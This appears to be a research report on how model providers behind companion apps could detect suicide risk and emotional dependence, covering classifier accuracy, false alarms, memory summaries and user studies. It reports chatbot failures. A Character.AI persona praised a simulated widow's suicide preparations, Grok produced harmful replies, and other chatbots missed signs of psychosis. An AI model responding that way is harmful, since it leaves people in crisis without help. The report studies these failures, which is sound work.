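OpenAI has published accuracy figures for its free classifier in *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). The figures are based on precision, the share of flagged texts that belong in the category, and recall (also called sensitivity), the share of texts in the category that the classifier flags. Lowering the score required for a flag catches more real cases but usually also flags more texts that don't belong. OpenAI summarizes this trade-off as the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier.

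| Category | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.841 |
| Self-harm, intent | 0.826 |
| Self-harm, instructions | 0.673 |
| Sexual content, for comparison | 0.950 |

OpenAI trained and tested the classifier on both production and public data, but the test set behind these figures contains only public samples, and therefore no API traffic. OpenAI ran the tests when it released the model in September 2024, before much of the companion market existed.

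The figures are also hard to apply to companion apps because the area under this curve depends on how common the category is in the test set. Self-harm is presumably much more common in texts collected to test moderation than in everyday chat. At the same recall, a classifier would have lower precision in everyday chat because there would be far more harmless messages for it to flag by mistake.

Anthropic gives no accuracy figure for its classifier, and its December 2025 results measure Claude's replies instead. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6 percent of single messages with clear risk and in 86 percent of longer test conversations about suicide and self-harm. The gap may be partly due to the longer tests also checking whether Claude asked clarifying questions and offered resources without being overbearing. Anthropic ran these tests on synthetic prompts without its own system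 prompt, whereas a companion app would add a persona.

### Language models that check a whole conversation

A large language model can do better than a small classifier when it has the whole conversation. Stamatis and colleagues tested this on 20,000 real sessions with Ash, from users who had agreed to share their data for research. They ran a language model on each session four times and flagged the session if at least three runs detected signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Clinicians then reviewed 600 random sessions without seeing the model's labels.

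The clinicians found such signs in six sessions. The model had flagged all six, along with five of the other 594, which gives a specificity (the share of sessions without such signs that it did not flag) of 99.2 percent. Six cases are too few to establish its sensitivity, which has a 95 percent confidence interval of 54 to 100 percent. Most of the authors work for Slingshot AI, the company that makes Ash.

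Ash's live classifier, which monitors users' messages during the conversation, missed more. Clinicians confirmed that 80 of the 20,000 sessions contained suicidal or self-harm content it had not caught. In 77 of those 80, Ash's conversational model had offered crisis resources without the classifier's help. A provider's model might similarly respond well to a distressed companion app user even if no one was alerted.

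Simulations let researchers control how openly a simulated user discloses distress. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) used 90 conversations in which simulated users had one of four levels of risk, from none to immediate, and disclosed it with varying directness. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared companion apps with general chatbots. They had a language model play six people, each with either suicidal thoughts or an explicit plan, in 960 conversations of 20 turns. Another model judged from the replies whether each chatbot had recognised the risk.

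| Chatbot | Fully recognised suicidal thoughts | Fully recognised an explicit plan |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, three personas | 62–88% | 17–28% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 77% |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 70% |

The scoring may partly explain why several chatbots did worse when the danger was plainer. If a chatbot missed a single message about a plan or an attempt, the whole conversation could count as partial recognition at most, and the planning conversations presumably contained more such messages. But GPT-5.5 passed every time under the same rule, so the conversations contained enough evidence to recognise the danger.

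Recognising the risk did not guarantee a safe reply. Grok fully recognised the risk in 85 percent of its conversations, yet 82.5 percent contained at least five instances of harmful behaviour. Liao and colleagues used the public apps rather than an API, so their results describe each product as users experience it.

Other work suggests that the most serious cases may take the most context to recognise. In *SuiChat-CN* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese group chats, models recognised suicide attempts poorly until they had most of the conversation. Group chats differ from private conversations with a companion, but a 20-message history could make attempts similarly hard to recognise.

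### When the crisis belongs to a character

People use companion apps to play out stories, including ones with murders, suicides and tearful goodbyes. *Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows how this affects a classifier. The researchers built a role-play companion platform on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with characters based on popular ones from Character.AI. For a week, 102 adults in Australia talked to the characters. The researchers screened all 17,305 exchanges with OpenAI's Moderation API and checked the flagged ones by hand.

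They also sorted the participants into four groups, using questionnaires on depression, loneliness and social anxiety:

| Group | Exchanges | Flagged for self-harm | Flagged for violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low on all three (57 people) | 9,211 | 36 (0.4%) | 1,249 (13.6%) |
| Mainly anxious (12) | 2,421 | 2 (0.1%) | 105 (4.3%) |
| Mild distress (10) | 1,661 | 6 (0.4%) | 84 (5.1%) |
| High on all three (23) | 4,012 | 26 (0.6%) | 220 (5.5%) |

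The most distressed group had the highest rate of self-harm flags, so the flag carries some information. But 36 of the 70 flags came from the healthiest group, which also produced most of the violence. A provider that treated every self-harm flag as a sign of someone in trouble would have raised about half of its alarms over people in that group.

These numbers count exchanges, not people, so a few enthusiastic role-players could account for many of them. Each exchange also includes the character's reply, which may have caused the flag. The study excluded people with serious mental-health conditions, so it cannot show how often the classifier would miss a person in acute crisis.

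Ignoring fiction would be a mistake, because some people find it easier to voice despair through a character. Suppose the woman and her companion are telling a story about a ship, and she writes, "Tell the crew I won't be aboard tomorrow." This may be a plot twist, but it may be a farewell if the summary notes that she disclosed suicidal thoughts on day 41.

The request contains some clues to which it is. The provider can see from the system prompt that this is a role-play app and who the companion is supposed to be. A real name from the memory summary might turn up in the story, or she might stop narrating and start writing as herself. A language model could weigh such clues better than a classifier that scores one line, but there seems to be no published test of how well this works on companion apps' requests.

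The persona can also make the risk harder to see in the model's replies. Liao and colleagues tested three Character.AI personas: a best friend, a therapist and a bullying cheerleader. All ran on the same default model, yet they recognised suicidal thoughts at rates ranging from 62 to 88 percent. A provider that relied on its model's replies to detect a crisis might therefore get different results from two apps whose users wrote similar messages.

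On Claude.ai, Anthropic also shows the helpline banner for fiction and for people worried about someone else. An unnecessary banner does little harm in an assistant that people use for many things. But if someone continues a vampire story every night on a companion app, the banner might appear every night, and they would probably stop noticing it.

### How many alarms would be false?

The number of false alarms depends heavily on how many users are at risk. OpenAI published estimates for ChatGPT in October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025):

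| Sign in ChatGPT conversations | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The categories overlap, and OpenAI cautions that small differences in measurement can change the estimates considerably because such conversations are so rare.

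Suppose a companion app has 100,000 weekly users and the same 0.15 percent, or 150 people, are at risk. A classifier with 90 percent sensitivity flags 135 of them and misses 15. If its specificity is 99 percent, it also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 99,850 users, or about 1,000 people, so only about one in eight of the people it flags is at risk.

Changing the assumptions gives very different results:

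| Assumptions, for 100,000 weekly users | At-risk users found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% at risk, sensitivity 90%, specificity 99% | 135 of 150 | about 1,000 | 12% |
| The same, with specificity 99.9% | 135 of 150 | about 100 | 57% |
| The first case, with 1.5% at risk | 1,350 of 1,500 | about 985 | 58% |
| 0.15% at risk, with the rates measured on Ash | 150 of 150 | about 840 | 15% |

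The last row shows why an accuracy figure from one service may not apply to another. Signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm appeared in 1 percent of Ash sessions, which was common enough that 55 percent of the sessions the language model flagged did contain them. With the same error rates on ChatGPT, whose users are less often at risk, most flags would be false alarms. Even on Ash, the team had to raise an earlier, more sensitive threshold because it flagged more sessions than clinicians could keep reviewing.

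ChatGPT's rate is a substitute for the companion-app rate, which is unknown. Companion apps may attract more people in distress. In Deng and colleagues' study, 45 of the 102 participants fell into the three more vulnerable groups, even though the study excluded people with serious conditions. But being in those groups doesn't mean they were suicidal, and many companion-app users may just enjoy the stories.

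Heavy use makes false alarms even more likely. The calculation assumes one verdict per person per week, but a provider that checks each message makes one verdict per message. At 160 messages a day, the woman sends 1,120 a week. With a specificity of 99 percent per message, the classifier would raise about 11 false alarms about her that week. If its errors were independent, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless message in 110,000 to keep her weekly chance of any false alarm at 1 percent. The errors wouldn't be independent, because a long horror story could cause the same mistake repeatedly.

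Each of her messages appears in ten requests, so rechecking the history in every request would multiply the alarms. Without a stable identifier, the provider might get ten alarms about one grim scene and have no easy way to combine them into a single case.

### The search for shared definitions

A provider's threshold depends on what it counts as a crisis and how it plans to respond, and companies have mostly decided this separately. In March 2026, Partnership on AI brought together more than 50 people at OpenAI's New York offices, including AI company staff, clinicians and people who had experienced suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They made a common benchmark a near-term priority because the companies were grading their own systems against their own standards.

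The primer for that workshop distinguishes between checking a single message, a conversation, several sessions, an account and signals from outside the service. It reports that the leading companies it examined have filters for at least single messages. Partnership on AI's follow-up analysis in June, *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*, lists detection across contexts and cultures as an unsolved problem. It adds that any assessment predicts real-world suicide and self-harm poorly, and that privacy risks constrain assessment further.

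Partnership on AI plans to turn this work into more detailed guidance. The workshop focused on general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and excluded products that other companies build on the same models.

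## What do shortened histories and memory summaries leave out?

The woman disclosed suicidal thoughts on day 41, and by day 90 that message is no longer among the recent ones. The provider receives a trace of it only if the software that shortens the history keeps one. Operators usually build that software to keep the companion convincing and the requests cheap.

Nobody seems to have published a test of how well companion apps' summaries preserve signs of risk. The closest evidence comes from medical records, benchmarks of conversational memory, simulated users and OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT.

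### Four ways to shorten a relationship

The simplest method is a sliding window, where the app sends a fixed number of recent messages and drops the rest. The app drops messages by age regardless of content, so a message about suicide stays in the window no longer than any other. The window in the example would have to hold about 12,000 messages, counting the companion's replies, to keep the disclosure until day 90.

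With a rolling summary, software condenses older messages into a note and rewrites the note as the conversation goes on, so the disclosure lasts only if every rewrite keeps it. If the app rewrites its summary each night, the disclosure must be kept through 49 rewrites to remain on day 90. If each rewrite had a 98 percent chance of keeping it, the chance that it would still be there on day 90 would be about 37 percent. Real software is less random, and a model instructed to keep health information might keep it every time. Without such instructions, newer information could replace the disclosure in any of the 49 rewrites.

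With retrieval, the app stores old messages or notes in a database and fetches the few that best match the current conversation. It fetches the woman's disclosure if she writes something similar to it. "Thank you for everything, sleep well" would more likely bring up other bedtime conversations. Tolan's system also searches with questions it generates itself, so it could find the disclosure if one of those questions were about past crises.

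An app can also store separate facts about the user, such as her job and her sister's name. What gets left out then depends on which facts the operator lets in and what later replaces them. In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) built such a system, modelled on technical reports and reverse-engineered accounts of consumer chatbots. After each session, the assistant could record or delete facts, and an allowlist kept incidental remarks out. The whole memory had to fit into 6,144 tokens, including 800 for facts about the user and 2,500 for dated session summaries. When it grew too long, the system dropped the oldest summaries first.

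That system kept only the 15 most recent sessions live. If the woman had one session a day, the summary of day 41 would be gone by day 57 at the latest. The disclosure could remain as a stored fact, but only if the allowlist permitted it. An operator that excluded health information to protect users' privacy would also exclude the disclosure.

Some warning signs are hard to store as facts. *ES-MemEval* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long-term emotional support, gives the example of a user who feels overwhelmed by a sister's engagement. The reaction makes sense only to someone who remembers the breakup the user mentioned earlier. A memory store could contain both events without recording the connection between them.

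Stored facts also go out of date. *FTA-Mem* (2026), which describes a memory system for long-term dialogue, shows a note about a person who has friends but feels they are too busy to talk. The system labelled this as the person's current state. A month later, the note could be wrong, or it could be the only remaining record of a long withdrawal from other people.

### What the memory benchmarks found

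*The Sleeping Agent* (Kyrkewood, 2026) compared several ways of fitting a long conversation into about 4,000 tokens. The test used ten dialogues from LoCoMo, a standard benchmark, averaging about 600 turns each. A model then answered 1,501 questions about what the speakers had said.

| What the model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The first session and the most recent text | 17% |
| Recent text and a condensed version of the rest | 24% |
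| The sessions scored as important word for word, and summaries of others | 38% |
| The same, with an instruction to keep dates and times | 47% |
| The whole dialogue (two of the ten dialogues only) | 71% |

Summaries were better than cutting off the older text, but they lost most of the information about when things happened. Only 3 percent of the dates, times and durations survived word for word. Adding one sentence to the summarising prompt raised this to 62 percent. The measure doesn't count paraphrases, so it may exaggerate the loss. Still, the model answered 16 percent of questions about timing correctly before the change and 47 percent after it.

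Without a date, a note that the woman in the example "has had suicidal thoughts" could refer to last night or to her teens. The original prompt also instructed the summarising model to discard "emotional reactions without factual content". This could remove much of what a companion app's user reveals about her state of mind, though it might be sensible for an office assistant.

Summaries also tend to lose exact wording. *KV-LTM* (2026) cites a test in which a researcher planted four instructions in each of 50 conversations, such as using a certain programming convention everywhere. Software compressed the conversations every 40 turns. Summaries preserved 14 percent of the instructions exactly, while retrieval preserved 89.5 percent. The summaries tended to drop words like "everywhere". A summary of the woman's messages might similarly turn "I think about it every night" into "she sometimes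 has dark thoughts".

These results come from single-author preprints, and other work has mixed findings. *LatentPress* (2026), which proposes a rival compression method, found that text summaries performed worst with all three models it tested. But *AgentMemBench* (2026) cites a system that summarised its own summaries and kept surprisingly high recall after shortening the text by more than 96 percent. How much a summary loses evidently depends heavily on its design.

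All of these benchmarks also make the task easier because each question points to the missing fact. If someone asks when Caroline went to her support group, a retrieval system can search for mentions of the group. When the woman says goodnight, the system has no such question to guide its search.

### Summaries of medical conversations

Hospitals have tested AI summaries more thoroughly, since doctors rely on them. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and Seddighzadeh (2026) trained a system to find important sentences in medical notes that an AI summary had left out. Two clinicians reviewed its findings for 25 hospital admissions. On average, each summary had 5.6 omissions that at least one clinician confirmed as clinically meaningful.

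Other studies have found similar results. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patients' charts. Their feedback was mostly positive, but the inaccuracies they reported were more often missing information than invented information. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues of 12,999 sentences, which found an omission rate of 3.45 percent and a hallucination rate of 1.47 percent. Even a small omission rate per sentence can add up to several omissions in a long record.

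The losses are probably worse for the kind of information a companion app handles. According to *Patient-Centered Summarization Framework for AI Clinical Summarization*, current models are poor at capturing the personal and emotional parts of a patient's conversation. *Mitigating Semantic Drift* (2025) studied AI summaries of counselling sessions, but it compared them with expert ratings of qualities such as the therapist's empathy, so it doesn't show whether the summaries kept what clients disclosed.

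*Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists* found no omissions in psychiatric notes that a model had rewritten in everyday language, though the model misinterpreted some clinical details and attributed others to the wrong person. The model's task was to make the notes easier to read, so omissions in summaries may come mainly from the need to save space.

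A companion app has to condense its records far more than a hospital does. If the woman's roughly 9,000 messages average 15 words, she has written about 135,000 words by day 90, or 900 for every word in the summary. A doctor who reads a chart summary can also open the full chart, but the provider can't open the operator's log.

### Does the missing history hide the risk?

A lost fact matters for safety only if it would have changed the assessment. The best test would run one classifier on the same conversations with and without their earlier messages, but few studies have done this for companion apps. In the Chinese group chats mentioned earlier, models needed most of the conversation to recognise suicide attempts.

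In ordinary chatbot conversations, the newest message may contain little of what the user has said. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) measured what share of the distinct content words in a user's messages appeared in the last one. In conversations with five or more user messages, the median was about 18 percent. The study measured vocabulary, not danger, but the result is another reason to check the whole request.

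Twenty messages may be enough to detect some patterns. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) examined 6,237 chatbot replies from 705 conversations in a dataset about delusions. When a reply contained a risk factor for psychological harm, the next reply was more likely than usual to contain it too. The request on day 90 includes ten of the companion's replies, so a provider could identify a cluster of such replies, but couldn't tell whether it began that evening or two months earlier.

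Some evidence also suggests that context matters less than one might expect. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) scored each chatbot reply together with only the user message before it. On average, the results closely tracked scores for whole conversations. However, the scores measured the chatbot's behavior, and the researchers did not test how earlier messages would change the reading of each exchange. For example, a kind reply to "sleep well" would score well even if the user was saying a final goodbye.

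The longest-running research on this problem is probably eRisk, a series of competitions in which software tries to detect mental disorders from people's online writing as early as possible. *SINAI at eRisk@CLEF 2025* (2025) describes one task as reading full conversations in sequence and detecting signs of depression. *Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2* (2026), a later entry, used a learned rule to decide when it had read enough.

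These systems accumulate evidence as they read, so at a person's 500th message they can use the previous 499. A provider that stores nothing would have only the last few messages and the operator's summary. A good result in eRisk would therefore be better evidence of what an operator could detect in its own logs than of what a provider could detect in separate requests.

### OpenAI's safety summaries

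OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk. A model trained for safety reasoning writes these notes, which are separate from ChatGPT's general memory of the user's preferences. ChatGPT uses them in later conversations only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

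The notes cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. Psychiatrists and psychologists helped OpenAI decide when the system should create a note, how much earlier context to consider and for how long. OpenAI says that it keeps the notes for "a limited time" but doesn't say how long. Even a few days would be much longer than the special mode lasts in Ash, the mental-health app. When Ash's classifier confirms a suicide risk, the app monitors the chatbot's replies more closely for at most five turns, or until the session ends, according to Stamatis and colleagues.

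OpenAI tested ChatGPT on difficult simulated conversations in which the risk became clear only gradually. In OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), it had announced in February that it was developing tests of this type. It reported these improvements in the rate of safe responses:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Long single conversations | 50% | 16% |
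| Several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

These figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates. If "50%" means a relative improvement, it could be a rise from 20 to 30 percent or from 60 to 90 percent. OpenAI also changed its policies and trained ChatGPT to use context more carefully, and it doesn't separate the effect of this training from the effect of the summaries. The gains within single conversations presumably came mostly from the training, since the earlier messages were already in the context.

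OpenAI also graded the summaries in more than 4,000 evaluations. They scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. In ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries.

The announcement covers only ChatGPT and doesn't mention a version for API customers. The compaction features that providers offer operators shorten conversations for general use, so a companion app can't assume that they will preserve the details of a crisis. An operator could write its own safety summaries, since it has the full log and can pay to have a model read it. But it would have to decide what to record and how long to keep it, and its companion's model may not have had the training that OpenAI gave ChatGPT.

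### Two summaries of the same woman

The following two notes are invented. Both describe the woman on day 90, here called Dana, and both are 150 words long. An operator might write the first to keep her companion, Theo, in character:

> Dana is 34, works the early shift at a garden centre and loves ferns, puns and old TV detective series. She calls Theo "Captain" after the ship story they have been writing since their first week. The crew is now stranded off an island with no harbour. Her sister Lena is getting married on 12 September, and Dana is making the table decorations, which she finds tiring. She had a hard time a while ago and Theo was there for her, which brought them closer. She likes talking late at night when the house is quiet. She would rather be listened to than advised. Her friend Priya is busy at the moment. Theo is warm, teasing and a little old-fashioned. He should ask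 after the ferns by name and open with a line from the story. He should not bring up her ex, Mark, or ask whether she has eaten.

The second is a note for safety:

> On day 41 the user wrote, as herself rather than in the story, that she was having suicidal thoughts but had no plan. The companion gave her a helpline number; she did not say whether she called. On day 43 she said she felt better, and she has not mentioned suicide since. It is not known whether she has attempted suicide before or is in treatment now. Her sister's wedding is on day 97. On days 78 and 86 she called it the last thing she had to get through. She has not mentioned meeting her friend Priya since day 60; before that they met weekly. On day 88 her character in the ship story gave away his belongings. This may be fiction. She sent 40 messages a day in the first days, 94 on day 41 and 160 today, mostly after midnight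 despite early shifts. Software wrote this note from the full log, and no person has checked it.

| Signal | Continuity summary | Safety summary |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts on day 41 | Reduced to "a hard time a while ago" | Kept, with the date and what followed |
| Remarks about the wedding | Reduced to tiredness | Kept, with dates |
| Loss of contact with Priya | Reduced to "busy" | Kept, with the date |
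| Possible hint in the ship story | Lost | Kept, and marked as uncertain |
| Rise in messages | Lost | Kept |
| Late nights | Kept as a preference | Kept, with her early shifts |
| Possible trouble with eating | Kept only as a subject to avoid | Lost |
| Theo's character | Kept | Lost |

Nothing in the first note is false. Traces of several warning signs appear in it, but as facts about Dana's tastes and her week. If she now writes "Thank you for everything, sleep well", a provider that receives this note has little reason to read the message as more than a good night. With the second note, the same message would justify at least gently asking how she is.

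The safety note also leaves out that Dana may have stopped eating properly. The only hint of this is an instruction to Theo not to mention it. A safety summary can cover only what the person or software writing it checks for.

The operator could send both notes. The second would add about 200 tokens to a 1,500-token request, a modest increase in cost. The greater harm would be to Dana's privacy, because her most sensitive disclosure would reach the provider 160 times a day. Unless the operator sets an expiry date, a note about a crisis could also affect how the companion treats her for months after the crisis has passed.

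### When the history is there and the model misses it

A model may still miss a crisis when it has the complete history. For Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), researchers and Stanford psychiatrists tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, using teen accounts where available. They compared single messages with longer conversations in which symptoms of conditions such as psychosis, mania and eating disorders emerged gradually.

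The "breadcrumbs" that the chatbots missed were in these longer conversations. One tester gave Gemini several signs of psychosis and then claimed to have invented a tool that could predict the future. Gemini asked what insights the tool gave. ChatGPT treated a tester's delusions about a celebrity as relationship trouble. Meta AI raised the possibility of disordered eating when a tester described vomiting after meals, but dropped the subject as soon as the tester blamed an upset stomach.

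In the last case, the warning sign came just one message earlier, so a longer window would not have helped. Common Sense Media calls the problem "memory without judgment". Claude did better than the others at connecting scattered signs. When a tester mentioned an impulsive tattoo, trouble concentrating and suddenly wanting to leave school, Claude treated them as a pattern and kept urging the tester to talk to an adult. The assessment relies mainly on such examples, and the tests predate OpenAI's safety summaries.

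Companions can fail in the same way. In one of the simulated conversations that Liao and colleagues ran on Character.AI, an elderly widow described her preparations for suicide to a best-friend persona. The persona called these preparations "loving" and "beautiful" and offered no crisis resource in any of the 20 turns, even though the whole exchange took place in a single conversation.

Min and colleagues tested whether an assistant with a memory would give appropriate support after a crisis. They based simulated users on the chatbot histories of 22 real people and ran 14,256 simulations of 60 sessions each. Halfway through two-thirds of the simulations, the user had a crisis involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or anxiety. Other models judged the assistant's replies against criteria the researchers had developed with clinicians.

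The assistant rarely gave harmful advice, but it often failed to follow up or help plan the next steps. When a user had been through a crisis involving suicidal thoughts and did not bring it up again, 59 percent of the sessions assessed lacked support that the clinicians considered necessary. When the user did bring it up, 31 percent did. People who mention their crisis again may get more help than those who don't, even if the assistant has a memory of the crisis in both cases.

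Very long histories also make recall less reliable. In *Convomem Benchmark* (2025), models that received every previous conversation in full correctly answered 82 percent of questions about those conversations at first, but only about 65 percent once there were 300 conversations. If Dana talks to Theo several times a day, she could reach 300 conversations within 90 days.

More memory can also do harm. Saltz and Leibowicz warn that it can sustain a delusion from one conversation to the next. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models stored facts about a user and tested whether these distorted the replies. The median failure rate was 97 percent in tests of whether memories made the models reinforce the user's biases. A companion that remembers Dana's belief that everyone would manage better without her might agree with it more readily.

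Even with an accurate memory of day 41, the companion faces a difficult choice about whether to mention it. If Theo asks about it, Dana might be relieved that someone remembered, or she might feel that she can't have an ordinary evening any more. Min and colleagues raise the same problem and do not recommend intervening more by default.

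## Which signs of emotional dependence can a provider detect?

Dana's 160 messages a day and her silence about her friend Priya may mean that she depends on Theo, or only that she enjoys the app while Priya is busy. To tell which, someone would have to know how her life has changed since she installed the app, and whether she could cut back if she wanted to.

No one seems to have published a study of dependence based on a companion app's API traffic. Most of the evidence comes from ChatGPT and Claude.ai, where the provider has each conversation in full, and from surveys of chatbot users.

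### Dependence, heavy use and attachment

Emotional dependence on a companion means relying on it for comfort or company in a way that is hard to control and that harms or displaces other parts of life. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) call a similar pattern "problematic use" in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*. The concept comes from research on gaming and internet addiction, and its criteria include needing more of an activity to get the same satisfaction, feeling distress when it is unavailable, failing to limit time spent on it and losing interest in other things.

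Most of these criteria compare two points in time. Telling whether Dana needs more of Theo than she used to requires knowing how much she needed before, and an attempt to cut down takes days to fail. She could therefore become dependent without ever writing an alarming message. A message that sounds dependent, such as "I can't live without you", might just be affectionate exaggeration.

Heavy use alone does not establish dependence. Suh and colleagues cite the researcher Kardefelt-Winther, who warns against treating frequent use of a technology as a problem when people can control it and it does not disrupt their lives. A housebound person might talk to a companion for five hours a day and be better off for it.

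Attachment, an emotional bond with the companion, can also exist without dependence. Suh and colleagues surveyed people who had taken part in a five-week experiment in 2024. Some of them had used a chatbot for at least ten minutes a day to talk about personal matters, and this group became more attached to the chatbot but reported no measurable rise in dependence. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) cites a survey by Liu and colleagues in which companion users with stronger attachment tended to have higher well-being but a less clear sense of self.

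Researchers usually measure dependence with questionnaires. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) developed one that includes statements about being sad and anxious at the thought of losing the connection with the AI. A model provider would have to infer such feelings from the requests the app sends.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic found in their own products

The most detailed analysis of a provider's own logs is *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers built 25 classifiers, each of which uses a language model to answer a question about a conversation. Five broad classifiers look for loneliness, vulnerability, self-esteem issues, problematic use and possible dependence. If a broad classifier flags a conversation, related narrower ones check for particular signs,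 such as affectionate language or pet names.

The researchers ran the classifiers on more than 3 million conversations in ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode. They compared a random sample of its users with "power users", people who had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. Power users triggered the classifiers more often, and triggered the one for pet names more than twice as often. Most of the roughly 6,000 power users who spoke mainly English triggered most classifiers rarely or never, but a few did so in over half of their conversations.

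OpenAI could attach these results to an internal user ID, so the researchers also tracked individual power users over three months. For each person with at least 14 days of use, they calculated the daily share of conversations that triggered a classifier and fitted a straight line to it. The line was flat or falling for most users and rose for a small group.

A provider could repeat this analysis on API traffic if the operator sent a stable identifier for each user. OpenAI's default logs would cover only a third of the study period, but the study stored only the classifiers' labels, and a provider could keep those for longer than the text.

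*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial from the same collaboration. The researchers assigned volunteers to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The 981 people who completed the four-week trial exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The assigned conditions had no significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use, but people who chose to use ChatGPT more had consistently worse outcomes.

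The trial required five minutes a day, or 140 minutes in total, and most participants stayed close to that. Phang and colleagues found statistically significant increases in dependence and decreases in contact with others among the tenth of participants who spent the most time. The researchers randomised the type of chatbot and conversation but not the amount of use, so growing dependence could have caused the extra use.

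Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) covers about 4.5 million Claude.ai conversations. It classed 2.9 percent as affective, meaning that the person had an emotional or psychological need, such as for counselling or relationship advice. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5 percent of all conversations. People's language tended to become slightly more positive during affective conversations. However, Anthropic did not analyse individual users or follow them over time, which it acknowledged made dependence difficult to study. Its position was much like that of an API provider that receives no identifiers, except that Anthropic had each conversation from the beginning.

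A later Anthropic study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), did look for dependence in single conversations. It analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. Its main subject was disempowerment, where AI use risks leaving people with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions that don't reflect their own values. The researchers thought attachment to the AI and reliance on it might make this more likely, so they had Claude Opus 4.5 grade each from none to severe. A user who tells the AI that it understands them better than anyone else does counts as moderately attached, and one who can't get through the day without it counts as severely reliant.

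More than 95 percent of Claude's grades were within one level of a human's. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a grade of "mild" counts as agreeing with "moderate", and that difference matters a great deal when deciding whether someone is dependent.

Sharma and colleagues also examined 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe reliance. In nearly all of them, users used the AI intensively for support. They often used it compulsively, dismissed other sources of help, or became distressed about message limits and lost conversations. In one group of severe cases, people consulted Claude before almost every action, including whether to shower or eat first.

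Conversations in that group ran from 40 to more than 300 exchanges, while each of Dana's requests contains about ten. If she asked Theo whether to shower or eat first, the provider might see one slightly odd question, but it couldn't tell from the request that this was her fiftieth that day.

### Studies that followed people for a year

Suh and colleagues asked 114 adults why they used AI, then surveyed them again about a year later. People who had been more motivated to use it, for any reason, then reported more problematic use. Their reasons for using AI seemed to matter more than how often they used it. Using it to manage feelings or overcome difficulties correlated with problematic use at 0.69, compared with 0.44 for frequency of use.

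The link between emotional use and problematic use may be weaker than it looks. Participants reported both in the same survey, and the scale for problematic use is partly about turning to AI to relieve anxiety or helplessness, so some of the correlation could come from asking nearly the same question twice. The survey's version of the scale also left out the two items that are probably closest to dependence, distress when AI is unavailable and failed attempts to cut down, because another part of the survey covered them.

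Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users for *Living with AI Companions* and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. People who used the chatbots intensively at first tended to still do so, and this continued use was associated with lower well-being. The effect was small. Someone one standard deviation above average in early intensity had later well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower through continued use, and early intensity had no significant direct link to later well-being.

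Spending less time with other people in person seemed to explain most of the connection between current chatbot use and lower well-being. But Zhang and colleagues measured all three in the second survey, so they can't tell whether chatbot use reduced time with people or whether people who already had little company turned to chatbots. Heavier users were also less likely to return for that survey. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but the people most at risk may still be under-represented.

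An API provider would hold only part of the data behind these findings:

| Study | Where the data came from | Data used | What a provider would hold for a companion app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phang and colleagues, log analysis | ChatGPT's voice mode | Full conversations, a user ID over three months, survey answers | The text of each request; the link over time only with a stable identifier; no survey answers |
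| Fang and colleagues | ChatGPT accounts set up for volunteers | Messages, time spent, questionnaires | Text, and time spent if an identifier is stable; no questionnaires |
| Anthropic | Claude.ai | Full single conversations | Usually only the recent part |
| Sharma and colleagues | Claude.ai | Full single conversations | Usually only the recent part |
| Suh and colleagues | Adults using various AI services | Survey answers on motives, purposes and frequency | Frequency on this app if an identifier is stable; purpose only as far as the text shows it |
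| Zhang and colleagues | Character.AI users | Survey answers on use, well-being and time with people | An estimate of time on the app if an identifier is stable; nothing on time with people |

### Where each sign can be found

| Where the sign appears | Signs of possible dependence |
|---|---|
| In the text of a request | Distress at parting or at an outage; statements of having nobody else; rejection of other help; pet names |
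| In request times, if an identifier is stable | Active days, messages per day, night-time share, and changes in any of them |
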